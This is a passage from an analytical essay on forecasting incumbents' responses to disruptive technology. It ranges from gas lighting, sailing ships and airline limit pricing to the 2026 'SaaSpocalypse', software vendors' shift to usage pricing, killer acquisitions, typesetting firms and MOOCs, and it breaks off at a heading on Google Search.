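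This explicit estimate of the incumbents' response was roughly right about the companies. But neither this writer nor the others foresaw the biggest improvement to gas lighting, the gas mantle. Invented in the 1880s by the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach, it was a mesh that glowed brightly when a gas flame heated it. It gave about six times as much light as older gas lamps, and from the 1890s it allowed gas to match electricity for lighting, according to National Grid's *Competition from Electricity 1870*. Hannah found in *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900* that London and Paris, the best-lit cities, still favoured gas in 1900, and that electricity mattered little in homes anywhere.

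Some rough arithmetic shows why the mantle mattered so much. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives figures from the economist William Nordhaus: an early gas lamp produced about 0.25 lumens per watt, and an electric bulb in 1883 produced 2.6, about ten times as much. But electricity at first cost about five times as much as gas, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. If the mantle got six times as much light from the same gas, electricity's advantage in efficiency fell from tenfold to less than twofold, far too little to make up for its higher price.

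But the mantle was a single large gain, while electric lighting kept improving. Lamps became five times as efficient between 1879 and 1913, and the price of electricity fell steeply in the early twentieth century. By the 1930s British homes were switching quickly. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that lighting took 93% of British gas in 1890, 80% in 1920, 50% in 1930 and 5% in 1950. (These figures show what people used gas for, so part of the fall reflects the growth of heating and cooking rather than lost lighting customers.)

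Electric lighting took about half a century to displace gas lighting after the panic of 1878. Investors who sold their gas shares were right that gas lamps would be replaced, but they were at least forty years early, and the companies went on to sell gas for heating.

The gas mantle is poor evidence for the sailing-ship effect, because Welsbach, an independent chemist, invented it and the gas companies benefited from it. It is better evidence that forecasters can spot a technology's room for improvement. A forecaster in 1878 couldn't have predicted the mantle, but could have noticed that an open gas flame turned very little of its energy into light, and that fixing this would keep gas lighting competitive for much longer.

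### Three explanations for a late gain

When an old product improves just as a new one arrives, people usually assume that worried managers put more money and effort into it. Daniel Snow, who wrote the paper on retreating firms with Ron Adner, found two other explanations that people tend to overlook, according to McGrath, a business-school professor who summarised Snow's 2008 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The old product may use parts developed for the new one, or the incumbent may lose the customers it served worst, which raises its average performance.

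The carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for a car's engine, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Engineers worked on it while electronic fuel injection was replacing it, but late carburettors also used electronic controls and exhaust sensors like those in injection systems. These hybrid designs contributed to the delay of about a year described earlier. Retreat could also make carburettors appear to improve. If carmakers first switched the models that carburettors suited worst to injection, the remaining carburettor cars would look more efficient on average even if the carburettor never changed.

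Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the gain comes from deliberate effort, the forecaster can assume faster improvement for as long as the money lasts and the product can still be improved. An agency that hires an operations manager and retrains its staff might gain several years this way, and the forecaster can ask about its budget.

If the gain comes from parts borrowed from the new product, the old product improves because the new one does. The forecaster shouldn't extend the gain as an independent trend, because the supplier of the parts can usually put them to better use in the new product. Sailing ships adopted iron hulls after steamships had them, as Rickard notes, and were then stronger in high winds, but iron didn't help them in a calm. Borrowing usually delays displacement only briefly, and it often ends with the incumbent switching entirely to the new technology.

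If the explanation is retreat, there may be no improvement to extend. The forecaster should then estimate each group of customers separately, because the incumbent may lose most customers quickly and keep the rest for decades. *The Collier Problem* reports that early steamships burned too much coal to deliver it economically to distant coaling stations, so sailing ships carried it. For a time, the spread of steam created work for sail. The last sailing ship without an engine, the *Pamir*, worked until it sank in 1957, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Return to Tradition*. A forecaster could have been right to predict both that sail would lose most ocean freight and that it would survive for another century.

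Retreat can also make a declining business look healthy. McGrath gives the example of the big American steel mills, whose results improved after smaller "mini-mills" took the cheapest part of the market and left them selling higher-margin steel. The industry later went through a massive restructuring. A forecaster who sees an incumbent's margins rising while its sales fall should suspect retreat before crediting its managers.

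### Checks a forecaster can run

The most useful check is to compare the rate of improvement before and after the threat. The forecaster should choose the date of the threat before looking at the data, because the argument about sail shows how much the result depends on that date. A good choice is the first year in which the incumbent lost customers to the entrant, or told its investors that it might. The comparison should follow the same kind of product sold to the same kind of customer throughout, which removes most of the effect of retreat. If the agency's translators became 3% faster every year both before and after AI arrived, the threat hasn't sped up their improvement so far.

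The next check is how close the product is to its limits. Filatrella and De Liso build such a limit into a model of two competing firms. Each firm's performance grows according to

P(t+1) = P(t) + γ · R(t) · exp(−M / (M − P(t)))

where P is performance, R is spending on research, γ is how well the firm turns money into results, and M is the highest performance that the technology can physically reach. As P gets closer to M, the same spending buys less. Halfway to the limit, it buys about 37% as much improvement as it did at the start, and at 80% of the limit less than 2%. In the model, the old technology's extra effort makes the new one overtake it later and at a higher level of performance.

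The exact curve is an assumption, so forecasters shouldn't apply these percentages to a real product. The model also isn't evidence for the sailing-ship effect. In the model, a firm without a rival spends nothing on research, so every improvement is by construction a response to the threat. But the general point about limits is sound. A forecaster should find the best performance anyone has achieved with the old technology, ask an engineer what the theoretical maximum is, and work out how much of the gap to the entrant would remain if the incumbent reached that maximum.

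To check whether the incumbent is borrowing from the entrant, the forecaster can list the changes behind a recent improvement in the incumbent's technology and ask where each came from. If most came from the entrant's technology, the incumbent's rate of improvement will depend on the entrant's progress and willingness to sell.

### How much room human work has

The same checks apply to people who work without AI but with other aids, such as glossaries, templates, ordinary software and better training. A translator who uses AI to write first drafts has adopted the new technology, which is a different counter-move.

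Some human work has little room to improve. Translators can read and type only so fast, and the best have used good dictionaries and glossary software for years. If clients care only about the cost per word, a tool that makes each translator 20% faster won't help much against a service that charges a tenth of the price.

There is often more room for improvement in how the work is organised. The agency takes three days to return a document, but the translation might need only half a day, with the rest spent in queues and waiting for approval. By cutting those waits, it could offer same-day delivery without anyone translating faster. The London coal ships made gains of this kind when changes on land let them sail more regularly. Offices that have never faced much competition may have the most to gain, as the gas companies did, because nobody has had a strong reason to look for savings. This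 could apply to some licensed professions and public agencies, but a forecaster should check for queues and idle time before assuming it.

Human workers can also retreat to the work for which clients still insist on a person, but this may save only a few of their jobs. If clients insist on a human translator for only a fifth of the agency's documents, that won't keep all thirty translators employed.

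The biggest difference from the historical cases is how fast the entrant improves. Reorganising, like adopting the gas mantle, gives an incumbent a one-time gain. The mantle helped gas lighting survive for decades partly because electric lamps took 34 years to become five times as efficient, and houses needed wiring. By van Geelen's estimate, the cost of a given AI task may have fallen more than fivefold in a single year, and an office that already has computers needs no new wiring. If clients choose mainly on price, even doubling human productivity might delay the agency's displacement by only months. The delay would be longer where clients choose on trust or responsibility, since cheaper computing does less to improve those.

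## Estimating price cuts and new ways of charging

If clients choose mainly on price, the translation agency's most obvious response is to charge less. It can do this in a day, without a new product or anyone's permission. But clients who would have stayed anyway also get the lower price, so a forecaster has to estimate whether the agency can afford the cut and how many clients it would keep.

### When a price cut pays

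Whether a price cut makes sense depends largely on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose a software company and the agency each have 100 customers who pay $100 a month. The software company spends $20 a month on each customer, and the agency spends $60, mostly on translators. If a cheaper AI rival appeared, each firm would lose 40 customers if it did nothing, but only 10 if it cut its price to $75.

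| Response | Customers kept | Software company's monthly profit | Agency's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| $75 for everyone | 90 | $4,950 | $1,350 |
| $75 only for the 40 who might leave | 90 | $6,450 | $2,850 |

(These profits leave out rent and other fixed costs.)

The general price cut slightly raises the software company's profit and reduces the agency's by over 40%, though both firms keep 1.5 times as many customers as they would have without it. A firm that earns m on each customer and cuts its price by d has to keep m/(m − d) times as many customers to earn the same profit. That is 1.45 times as many for the software company and 2.67 times as many for the agency.

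Revenue is a poor guide here because it rises from $6,000 to $6,750 for both firms. A price cut can also lower revenue if few customers were going to leave. If only 20 customers would have left and the cut kept 15 of them, revenue would fall from $8,000 to $7,125.

Both firms do best in the last row of the table. A discount offered only to customers who might leave can be profitable even when margins are thin, as long as the firm can identify those customers and the others don't demand the same price. So a forecaster should check whether the incumbent can charge customers different prices, as well as its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supply).

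The agency's marginal cost also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. This month it has already paid its translators, so an extra document costs it almost nothing, and accepting a low price is better than leaving staff idle. Over two years it has to cover their salaries or let them go. Incumbents with large fixed costs can therefore sustain a price war for longer than a forecaster would expect from their accounts, but not indefinitely.

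The least reliable number in the example is the 30 customers that the price cut saved. They might stay if the rival charges $70, but hardly any would if it charges $10. A forecaster can estimate this number from the effects of earlier price changes, or by asking customers what discount would keep them.

### Fares before Southwest arrived

Incumbents sometimes cut prices before an entrant has sold anything. The best-known evidence comes from Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson's *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), a study of the major US airlines and Southwest, a low-cost rival expanding across the country.

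As with sailing ships, it is hard to know when the threat began. Goolsbee and Syverson dated it from the way Southwest grew. The airline would start flying from an airport to a few destinations and add others later. Once it served both airports on a route but did not yet fly between them, the chance that it would soon fly that route rose abruptly. They used ticket data from 1993 to 2004 to track the established airlines' fares on such routes before and after that moment, allowing for each airline's general fare changes over the same period.

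The established airlines cut their average fares by roughly a sixth when Southwest threatened to enter a route but had not yet done so. These early cuts made up more than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares. The cuts were largest on routes that one or a few airlines had dominated, where margins had presumably been high. They were also narrowly targeted, as fares fell on routes from Chicago's Midway airport, where Southwest flew, but not on routes from O'Hare, the city's bigger airport.

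Economists call it limit pricing when an incumbent keeps its price low to discourage entry. The strategy is slightly puzzling because an entrant should know that the incumbent can change its price at any time. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts offered an explanation in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982). If the entrant doesn't know the incumbent's costs, a low price can be a sign that they are low and that competing would be hard. The airlines may have had a different aim. Their passenger numbers rose as they cut fares, which fits an attempt to win customers' loyalty before Southwest arrived. An airline doing that has accepted that Southwest is coming and is trying to lose less.

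Southwest went on to enter many of these routes despite the cuts, but its price advantage on arrival was smaller than a comparison with the old fares would have suggested. A forecast that assumes customers will save 40% by switching, because that is the gap today, probably overstates the saving wherever incumbents have high margins and can see the entrant coming.

Airlines are a favourable case, though, because filling an empty seat costs very little and an airline can change a fare overnight. The agency could do neither so easily.

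### Best Buy and price matching

In January 2012 Forbes published *Why Best Buy Is Going out of Business...Gradually*, by the business writer Larry Downes. He predicted that the company would fail but gave no date. Best Buy was the biggest electronics chain in the US, and its main rival, Circuit City, had already closed. Shoppers were looking at televisions in Best Buy's stores and then buying them from Amazon, a habit known as showrooming. Downes also devoted much of the article to Best Buy's poor service, including online orders that it had cancelled just before Christmas.

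Hubert Joly took over as chief executive that September. After a trial over the holidays, Best Buy permanently adopted a policy in early 2013 of matching the prices of Amazon and other large online retailers. This was the selective discount from the table. Customers who never checked Amazon paid the normal price, while those who did had a reason to buy the television in front of them, in a store that Best Buy had already paid for and staffed.

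Best Buy survived. In its 2019 financial year it had sales of about $43 billion, and its share price was several times what it had been at the end of 2012.

Price matching wasn't the only reason Best Buy survived. The chain also cut costs, shipped online orders from its stores, and rented space inside them to manufacturers such as Samsung and Microsoft. Amazon had to collect sales tax in more and more states, which removed part of its price advantage. Survival was still hard on Best Buy's staff, since the chain announced in 2012 that it would close 50 large stores.

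This case is a limited guide to AI, mainly because the price gap is so much larger. Amazon and Best Buy bought the same televisions from the same manufacturers, so Best Buy could match Amazon's price and still make some money. To match a service that charges a tenth as much, the agency would have to charge less than it pays its translators.

### Why AI agents threaten seat-based pricing

Business software has the opposite cost structure to the agency, and its vendors have had to respond to AI in public. Most of them sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning customers rent a program that runs on the vendor's computers. They have usually charged by the seat, a fixed fee for each employee who uses the program. A customer that replaces staff with AI agents therefore needs fewer seats, as ServiceNow's customers do in the Citrini essay. *3 factors that will separate the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ winners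 from losers* (Brady, 2026) quotes Milan Shetti, who runs Rocket Software, which charges by usage: "if AI improves productivity, the number of users goes down."

Investors acted on this fear early in 2026. On January 12 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. By February 23 the S&P Software & Services Index, which includes Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, had lost 25%, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One of the worst days came in early February, after Anthropic released free plug-ins for tasks such as sales and legal review. The index fell 4%, wiping out more than $285 billion, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell nearly 20%. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called it the "SaaSpocalypse". (The slide began almost six weeks before the Citrini essay appeared.)

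One fear was that agents would replace the people who use the software, and another was that customers would use AI to write their own. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, replaced the system it rented to manage its web pages with one it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) describes how two CNBC reporters who couldn't code built a working copy of a project-management dashboard in under an hour. A vendor can address the first fear by charging for something other than seats, but that doesn't help much against the second, because a customer with its own program doesn't need the vendor's, whatever the pricing.

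By March there was little evidence for the second fear, that AI would cut out software vendors. Bill Vass, the technology chief of the consultancy Booz Allen, expected this to happen, but he told Tech Brew that companies weren't yet cancelling their contracts. A product officer at Wrike, a project-management company, pointed out that dashboards had been easy to build for years and that the hard part was reliability, security and fixing bugs. Wrike has an interest in that answer, but it explains why customers who could quickly copy a product might still keep paying for it.

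### Prices went up first

Unlike the airlines, the software vendors raised prices. Research by the consultancy Gartner, cited by Tech Brew, found that customers renewing their contracts often faced increases of 10 to 20%. Brady also describes vendors pushing through aggressive increases, some of them to recover their spending on AI.

Raising prices can be a rational response to a threat. A customer that has built its work around a program can't leave this year, and the vendor may prefer to take the money now. But the higher revenue makes the incumbent look safe to forecasters, even as each increase gives customers another reason to switch or build their own software. Faisal Masud, who runs part of HP's services business, expected a correction in which prices would fall as technology chiefs negotiated harder. Anyone judging a software company's growth should therefore try to separate the effect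 of higher prices from that of increased use.

### Charging for work instead of people

Vendors also began to charge for what the software does. Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customer relationships, launched its Agentforce AI agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation and later added a price per action. Fin, a customer-service company that Salesforce bought in 2026, charged about a dollar for each query its agent resolved. HP was considering charges based on results such as the number of support tickets eliminated. A vendor that charges this way no longer loses money whenever a customer cuts staff. No vendor makes this change in the Citrini essay.

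A hypothetical customer employs 100 support staff and pays its vendor $150 a month for each seat. If AI agents take over the work of 40 of them, the vendor loses $6,000 a month. But if those 40 people handled 20,000 conversations a month, the vendor could charge $2 for each conversation the agents now handle and collect $40,000. The customer could pay this much because it would be buying labour out of its wage budget, which is much bigger than its software budget.

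The $2 price per conversation may not last. Suppose each conversation costs the vendor 50 cents to run, and competition pushes the price down to 60 cents. The vendor then collects $12,000, twice the seat revenue it lost, but keeps only $2,000 after costs. If it used to keep 80% of its seat revenue, it has lost $4,800 of gross profit there, so its total gross profit falls by $2,800 even though its revenue rises.

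The cost of running agents is a problem for software companies. 刘 (2026), in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, explains that one task may take several calls to a model, searches, outside tools and sometimes a human check, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs very little. 刘 cites a report in which the Boston Consulting Group advises software companies to accept gross margins of 50 to 60% on new AI products at first, and warns that some may never reach the 80 to 90% traditional for software. The consultancy thinks a mix of per-seat and usage charges will suit most valuable AI products better than charging purely by result.

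Gartner estimated in July 2026 that AI agents threaten up to $234 billion of spending on business software by 2030, about a fifth of the total. This is closer to an estimate of exposure than a forecast of losses, because some of that spending will move from per-seat fees to usage charges and stay with the same vendors. George Brocklehurst of Gartner expects the industry to change but survive.

As with adoption, the firm's survival doesn't help the workers, because the vendor earns the most from its new charge when the customer's 40 support staff lose their jobs.

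### The results of December 2, 2026

Software shares recovered part of their losses during the year. They jumped on February 24, when Anthropic announced that its agents would connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit and others instead of bypassing them. In late August, Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) argued in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn’t* that the panic had gone too far. They put the value lost over the previous year at about $2 trillion. By then, the travel company Booking Holdings was close to its record high, and Salesforce's shares had risen about 12% around its results, after falling roughly 20% since January. Salesforce's chief, Marc Benioff, said that the number of seats had grown and that few customers were leaving.

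Salesforce, Snowflake and C3.ai reported their results for the quarter to the end of October on December 2. Salesforce mostly sells per-user subscriptions. Snowflake stores and processes companies' data, and C3.ai sells AI applications to large organisations.

| | Salesforce | Snowflake | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of charging | Seats, with extra charges for AI agents | Usage, as before | Large contracts, now moving to usage |
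| Revenue on the year | Up 13%, or about 9% without an acquisition | Up 43%; product revenue up 45% | Down about 29% |
| Sign of strain | Free cash flow down 33% | Product gross margin down from 76% to 72.6% | Full-year forecast withdrawn |
| Shares in 2026 | Down about 27% | Up 35% before the results | Down about 40% |

Salesforce's third-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, including $470 million from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Revenue still grew 9% without Informatica, but the new charges are small next to the old ones. Agentforce was bringing in $1.5 billion a year by the summer, about 3% of the company's expected revenue for the year. If seat revenue fell by 5%, the loss would be larger than Agentforce's entire revenue.

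Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Benioff told analysts seats were "durable". The day he said this, Salesforce released a plug-in that lets people use its software from inside ChatGPT. 刘 notes that Salesforce is exploring usage charges for the plug-in, which would give it some income from people who no longer open its own program. Salesforce is well placed to collect these charges because it holds the customer records that an agent needs and can limit outsiders' access to them.

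Snowflake is the success of the three. *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes its success to companies needing a central store of data to feed their AI models. Snowflake charges for computing and storage, so it earns more whenever an AI agent runs more queries. Its margin fell because AI work costs more to run, and EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026) reports that the company lowered its margin forecast for the year to 73.5%. Management told analysts that it was putting adoption of its AI products ahead of margin, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). This has worked so far, since applying each year's margin to that year's product revenue gives a gross profit from products nearly 39% higher than a year before.

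C3.ai took the biggest risk when it stopped selling its older platform and applications separately and rebuilt the company around C3 Code, a tool that writes business applications from a plain description. Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $53.2 million, down from $75.1 million a year earlier. C3 Code starts at $1,000 a month, and *C3.ai Stock Plunges 19% After Hours as It Pulls Its Full-Year Forecast* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that replacing a few large contracts takes many small customers. At the starting price, C3.ai would need about 7,300 customers to replace the lost $22 million a quarter. The company didn't disclose how many it has.

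### Why the same response worked so unevenly

Snowflake didn't change its prices in response to AI, because it already charged by usage. Its results are evidence that usage-based pricing is useful to have when AI arrives, but they are little evidence of whether a company can switch to it in time. The results above therefore don't show that usage-based pricing works for some companies and not for others.

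What the company charges for seems to matter more. AI agents make more use of stored data, so revenue from charging for data processing grows. They may reduce the number of people who log in, which would shrink revenue from charging per person. They also make it cheaper to write business applications, which C3.ai was selling, so its customers have new ways to replace its product and a new price list can't do much to help.

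A company's finances when it changes its pricing also matter. Salesforce can add charges for agents while its seats still bring in billions, so it can afford to get the price wrong a few times. C3.ai is replacing income that has already fallen. Its revenue was also about $52 million in the previous quarter, so the new pricing model isn't the obvious cause of the drop, but it hasn't yet produced a recovery.

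A fall in revenue is normal when a company changes how it charges, so it is hard to judge C3.ai this early. When Adobe stopped selling its design software outright in 2013 and offered only subscriptions, customers who would have paid a large sum at once began paying monthly. Adobe's annual revenue dropped from about $4.4 billion to under $4.1 billion, then passed its old level by 2015. Adobe kept reporting its subscriber numbers, so investors could see that the lost revenue was coming back. But C3.ai's chief executive, Tom Siebel, admitted that the company doesn't yet have much data to predict how customers will use the new product, according to Ehsan. A forecaster should give much less weight to an announced switch than to one with published customer numbers.

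Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of pricing from that of their other differences. They mainly help rule out two simple forecasts, that AI will shrink all software companies and that changing their pricing will save them.

### Reading share prices

Falls in share prices are often cited as evidence of displacement, but they are easy to misread. A share price reflects expected profits for many years ahead. A 25% fall could equally reflect a one-in-four chance that the companies become worthless or a certainty that they will earn a quarter less forever. Only the first case involves possible displacement.

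Share prices also move on small differences from what investors expected. Salesforce beat forecasts for the quarter, but its shares still fell more than 10% in late trading, largely because the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the next quarter was 1% below what analysts wanted. Investor opinion can also reverse. Security software shares fell in February when Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in code. By November, an analyst at William Blair told MarketWatch (*Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026) that investors had stopped seeing security companies as threatened by AI and now saw them as necessary for adopting it.

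Share prices reflect how a firm's owners are doing, and its customers and staff can fare quite differently. Salesforce's earnings per share rose 13% even though its net income fell 2.5%, because it had bought back many of its own shares. C3.ai cut 26% of its staff earlier in the year, according to 中财网's *C3.ai转型AI编码工具撤回全年指引 股价暴跌超25%* (2026), and its share price doesn't show how those people are doing.

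Share prices, like historical rates of diffusion, already partly reflect incumbents' responses, because investors try to predict them. A forecaster who starts from a fall in share prices and then subtracts the full response would count part of it twice.

Share prices are still useful for comparing firms and for dating a threat, since they show when investors began to take it seriously. The gap between Snowflake and C3.ai was a sign that investors weren't treating all software firms as equally threatened. Better evidence of displacement is how many customers leave, how many seats the rest renew and what they pay. If Benioff is right that customers are hardly leaving, Salesforce has not been displaced, regardless of its share price.

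Companies choose which of these numbers to publish. Salesforce reported Agentforce's revenue for four quarters, then left it out in December, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). Instead, it published the number of tasks its agents had completed, 7.2 billion in the quarter. There may be an innocent reason, since Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into ordinary licences, which makes their revenue harder to separate. But the task count can't show whether the new charges are making up for lost seats, which the revenue figure could have helped to show.

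## Estimating whether incumbents will adopt or buy the new technology

If the translation agency can't compete on price, it can still sell AI translation, using a model rented from an AI company. Whether the owner does this depends on how much the agency earns from its old way of working and how likely a competitor is to take those earnings.

### What an incumbent gains by moving

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a firm with a secure market has less reason to innovate than an outsider. Suppose the firm earns 100 a year, and an innovation would let whoever introduced it earn 120. The firm would gain only 20, because the new profit replaces the old. An outsider with no existing profit to replace would gain the full 120. If the innovation costs 50 a year, only the outsider has reason to pursue it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

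Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued the opposite in 1982. In their model, whoever spends the most gets the only patent on the new technology. Suppose a monopoly earns 100, but two rivals would earn 40 each because competition pushes prices down. The incumbent keeps 100 if it wins the patent and drops to 40 if it loses, so it will pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out. The entrant would go from nothing to 40, so it will pay at most 40 to get in.

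In Arrow's argument, an incumbent that does nothing keeps earning 100, while in Gilbert and Newbery's it loses 60. Which argument applies therefore depends on whether someone else will bring the technology to market anyway. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, reconciles the two similarly, by asking how many profitable sales a successful innovator could win or protect.

A forecaster can combine the arguments in one made-up example. An incumbent earns 100 now, would earn 120 with the new technology, and would fall to 40 if an entrant introduced it instead. If p is the chance that an entrant will do so, adopting is worth

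120 − [(1 − p) × 100 + p × 40] = 20 + 60p

With no threat of entry, the incumbent gains 20 from the new technology, as in Arrow's case. If an entrant is certain to come, the incumbent gains 80. An entrant that expects to earn 40 therefore has the stronger incentive when the probability of entry, p, is below one third, and the incumbent has it when p is above one third. Managers act on the p they believe, so a firm that dismisses a real threat will behave as if it had none.

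*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's 2006 survey of the research, notes that this result weakens if the new technology makes the old one worthless. The entrant would then become a monopolist itself, so it has as much to gain as the incumbent has to protect. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if spending on research only raises the chance of success, an incumbent facing this kind of innovation invests less than its challenger, because it keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds. But if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert found plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

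The best test comes from hard disk drives. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Igami estimated how far the two sizes competed for the same buyers, then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. The established makers had lower innovation costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first, yet they were slower to adopt the smaller drives. Reluctance to eat into their own sales explained at least 51% of the gap.

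That favours Arrow, though the industry had many makers, and none could have kept the smaller drives off the market by moving early. It also means some of what looks like slow management is sensible reluctance, which a forecaster can estimate from the profits on the old product. Incumbents that start late may still survive. Sood and Tellis found that incumbents were significantly more likely than entrants to disrupt a market.

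### Buying the entrant to use it or to bury it

In Gilbert and Newbery's example, the entrant's business is worth 40 to its owners and 60 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that if firms can sell their patents, the more efficient inventor wins the patent race. The incumbent can then buy the patent, so its research budget is a poor predictor of whether it will end up with the technology.

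An incumbent that buys a rival may use its product or shelve it, and the motive is hard to see from outside. Shapiro describes the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms developing enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. US regulators reviewed the merger in 2003 and 2004 and let it stand, which Shapiro questions because the merger ended the competition between them. The treatment Genzyme brought to patients in 2006 came from its own research, not Novazyme's. Genzyme could have made that choice to bury a rival's product or because it had compared the candidates and picked the best.

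In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma compared thousands of drug projects and found that buyers were less likely to continue an acquired project if it overlapped with a drug they already sold, especially if that drug had little competition. They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to stop a future rival. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 acquisitions by the five biggest US technology companies. They found that the buyers discontinued most of the products, but identified only one deal as a possible attempt to eliminate a competitor. In most cases the buyer seemed to want the technology or the staff.

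These figures suggest a low starting probability, perhaps one in twenty, that an incumbent buying a start-up intends to shut down its technology. The figure is probably lower still for AI. A drug patent can keep other firms out for years, but almost any software developer can build a translation service on a rented model. If the incumbent buys one start-up for 40 and then another for 40, it has spent 80 to protect 60.

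The bargain also fails if the entrant finds customers of its own. Suppose the incumbent would still earn 70 alongside an entrant earning 50. Keeping the entrant out is then worth only 30 to the incumbent, and the entrant's owners won't sell for that.

### What customers still need from the old firm

Incumbents often adopt a new technology badly and survive anyway. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, from 1886 to 1990. New kinds of machine arrived in 1949, 1965 and 1976, and the old engineering skills were of little use in building them. According to the account of Tripsas's work in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014), the established makers invested at least as much as the newcomers but built worse machines. Even so, newcomers displaced them in only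 one of the three transitions, according to *Tripsas (1997)*, a student summary of the study on StudySmart.

A forecaster who compared the machines would have been wrong about two of the three. Tripsas attributed the difference to complementary assets, above all fonts. The established firms owned large libraries of typefaces, some dating from the 1800s, which newcomers found hard to copy. Tripsas said in UC Santa Barbara's *How Firms Adapt To Technology* that the libraries gave the firms time to learn the new technology.

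The protection lasted until fonts were no longer tied to particular machines. In the 1980s the software company Adobe introduced PostScript, a language that let any compatible printer print the same page. Font-design software followed in 1986, and by 1988 anyone with the right desktop tools could make type, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*. One of the old makers, Mergenthaler Linotype, had licensed its fonts to Adobe. The deal earned Linotype money but gave Adobe the fonts it lacked.

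So a forecaster should ask whether the incumbent has a scarce asset and how long it will stay scarce. The agency's archive of past translations may be less valuable than it looks, because each client presumably has copies of its own documents and could give them to an AI service in an afternoon. The agency's willingness to accept liability for errors would be harder to copy.

Complementary assets can also lead a firm to build the wrong product. Wu and his co-authors give the example of NCR, a maker of cash registers that bought a computer company in 1953. It had the company's next computer designed around decimal arithmetic, partly because binary machines scared its salesmen. Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989, but its managers wanted a digital camera that would print on the instant film they made their money from. Customers were happy to look at pictures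 on a screen, and Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001. (Kodak tried something similar.)

Research spending is therefore weak evidence that an incumbent will adopt successfully. A better test is to compare its new product with what a firm with no old business would build. If the agency offers AI translation only with a full human check, at 80% of the old price, its owner is protecting the translators' work and will lose clients with routine documents.

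### Universities and free online courses

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-taught a free online course on artificial intelligence that attracted about 160,000 people. Thrun then founded Udacity to offer more such courses, and predicted in *Wired* in March 2012 that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. That December, Nathan Harden wrote in *The American Interest* that half of America's roughly 4,500 colleges would disappear within 50 years, if not much sooner. By 2013 Christensen was predicting that half of US universities would go bankrupt within about 15 years. They reasoned that few students would pay for an ordinary lecture when they could watch the best lecturers free.

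Universities responded by supplying the courses. Stanford, Princeton, Michigan and Pennsylvania put theirs on Coursera, a company that two other Stanford professors had started, and Harvard and MIT each committed $30 million to edX, a joint non-profit. This fits the advice of Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018), who argue that incumbents should cooperate with each other when a new technology replaces their means of distribution. The replacement effect was also small, because the free courses didn't lead to a degree. Universities could give away lectures and keep charging for degrees, which employers recognised and new companies had no authority to award.

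Another problem was that few people finished the courses. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) that about 3% of people who registered for Harvard's and MIT's courses in 2017–18 completed them, compared with nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate. San José State University tried Udacity courses for credit in 2013 and suspended them within months, after disappointing pass rates. Udacity turned to job training, and the consultancy Accenture bought it in 2024. Harvard and MIT sold edX in 2021 for $800 million to 2U, which filed for bankruptcy protection three years later.

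Online teaching spread, mostly through the universities themselves. The share of US students studying entirely online rose from about one in eight in 2012 to about one in four in 2022, after the pandemic had pushed many colleges to teach online. In 2014, Georgia Tech began an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais found in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019) that the program mainly attracted people who would not otherwise have taken a degree, so it took few students from existing courses.

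The number of US colleges fell from about 4,700 in 2012 to about 3,900 a decade later. This is weak evidence for the predictions, because nearly all of the fall was among for-profit colleges, which had been losing students amid federal investigations and tighter rules on student aid. Thrun's and Harden's predictions can't be proved wrong until 2062. Christensen's prediction comes due in two years, and nothing so far suggests a collapse on the scale it would now require.

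### Google Search after ChatGPT

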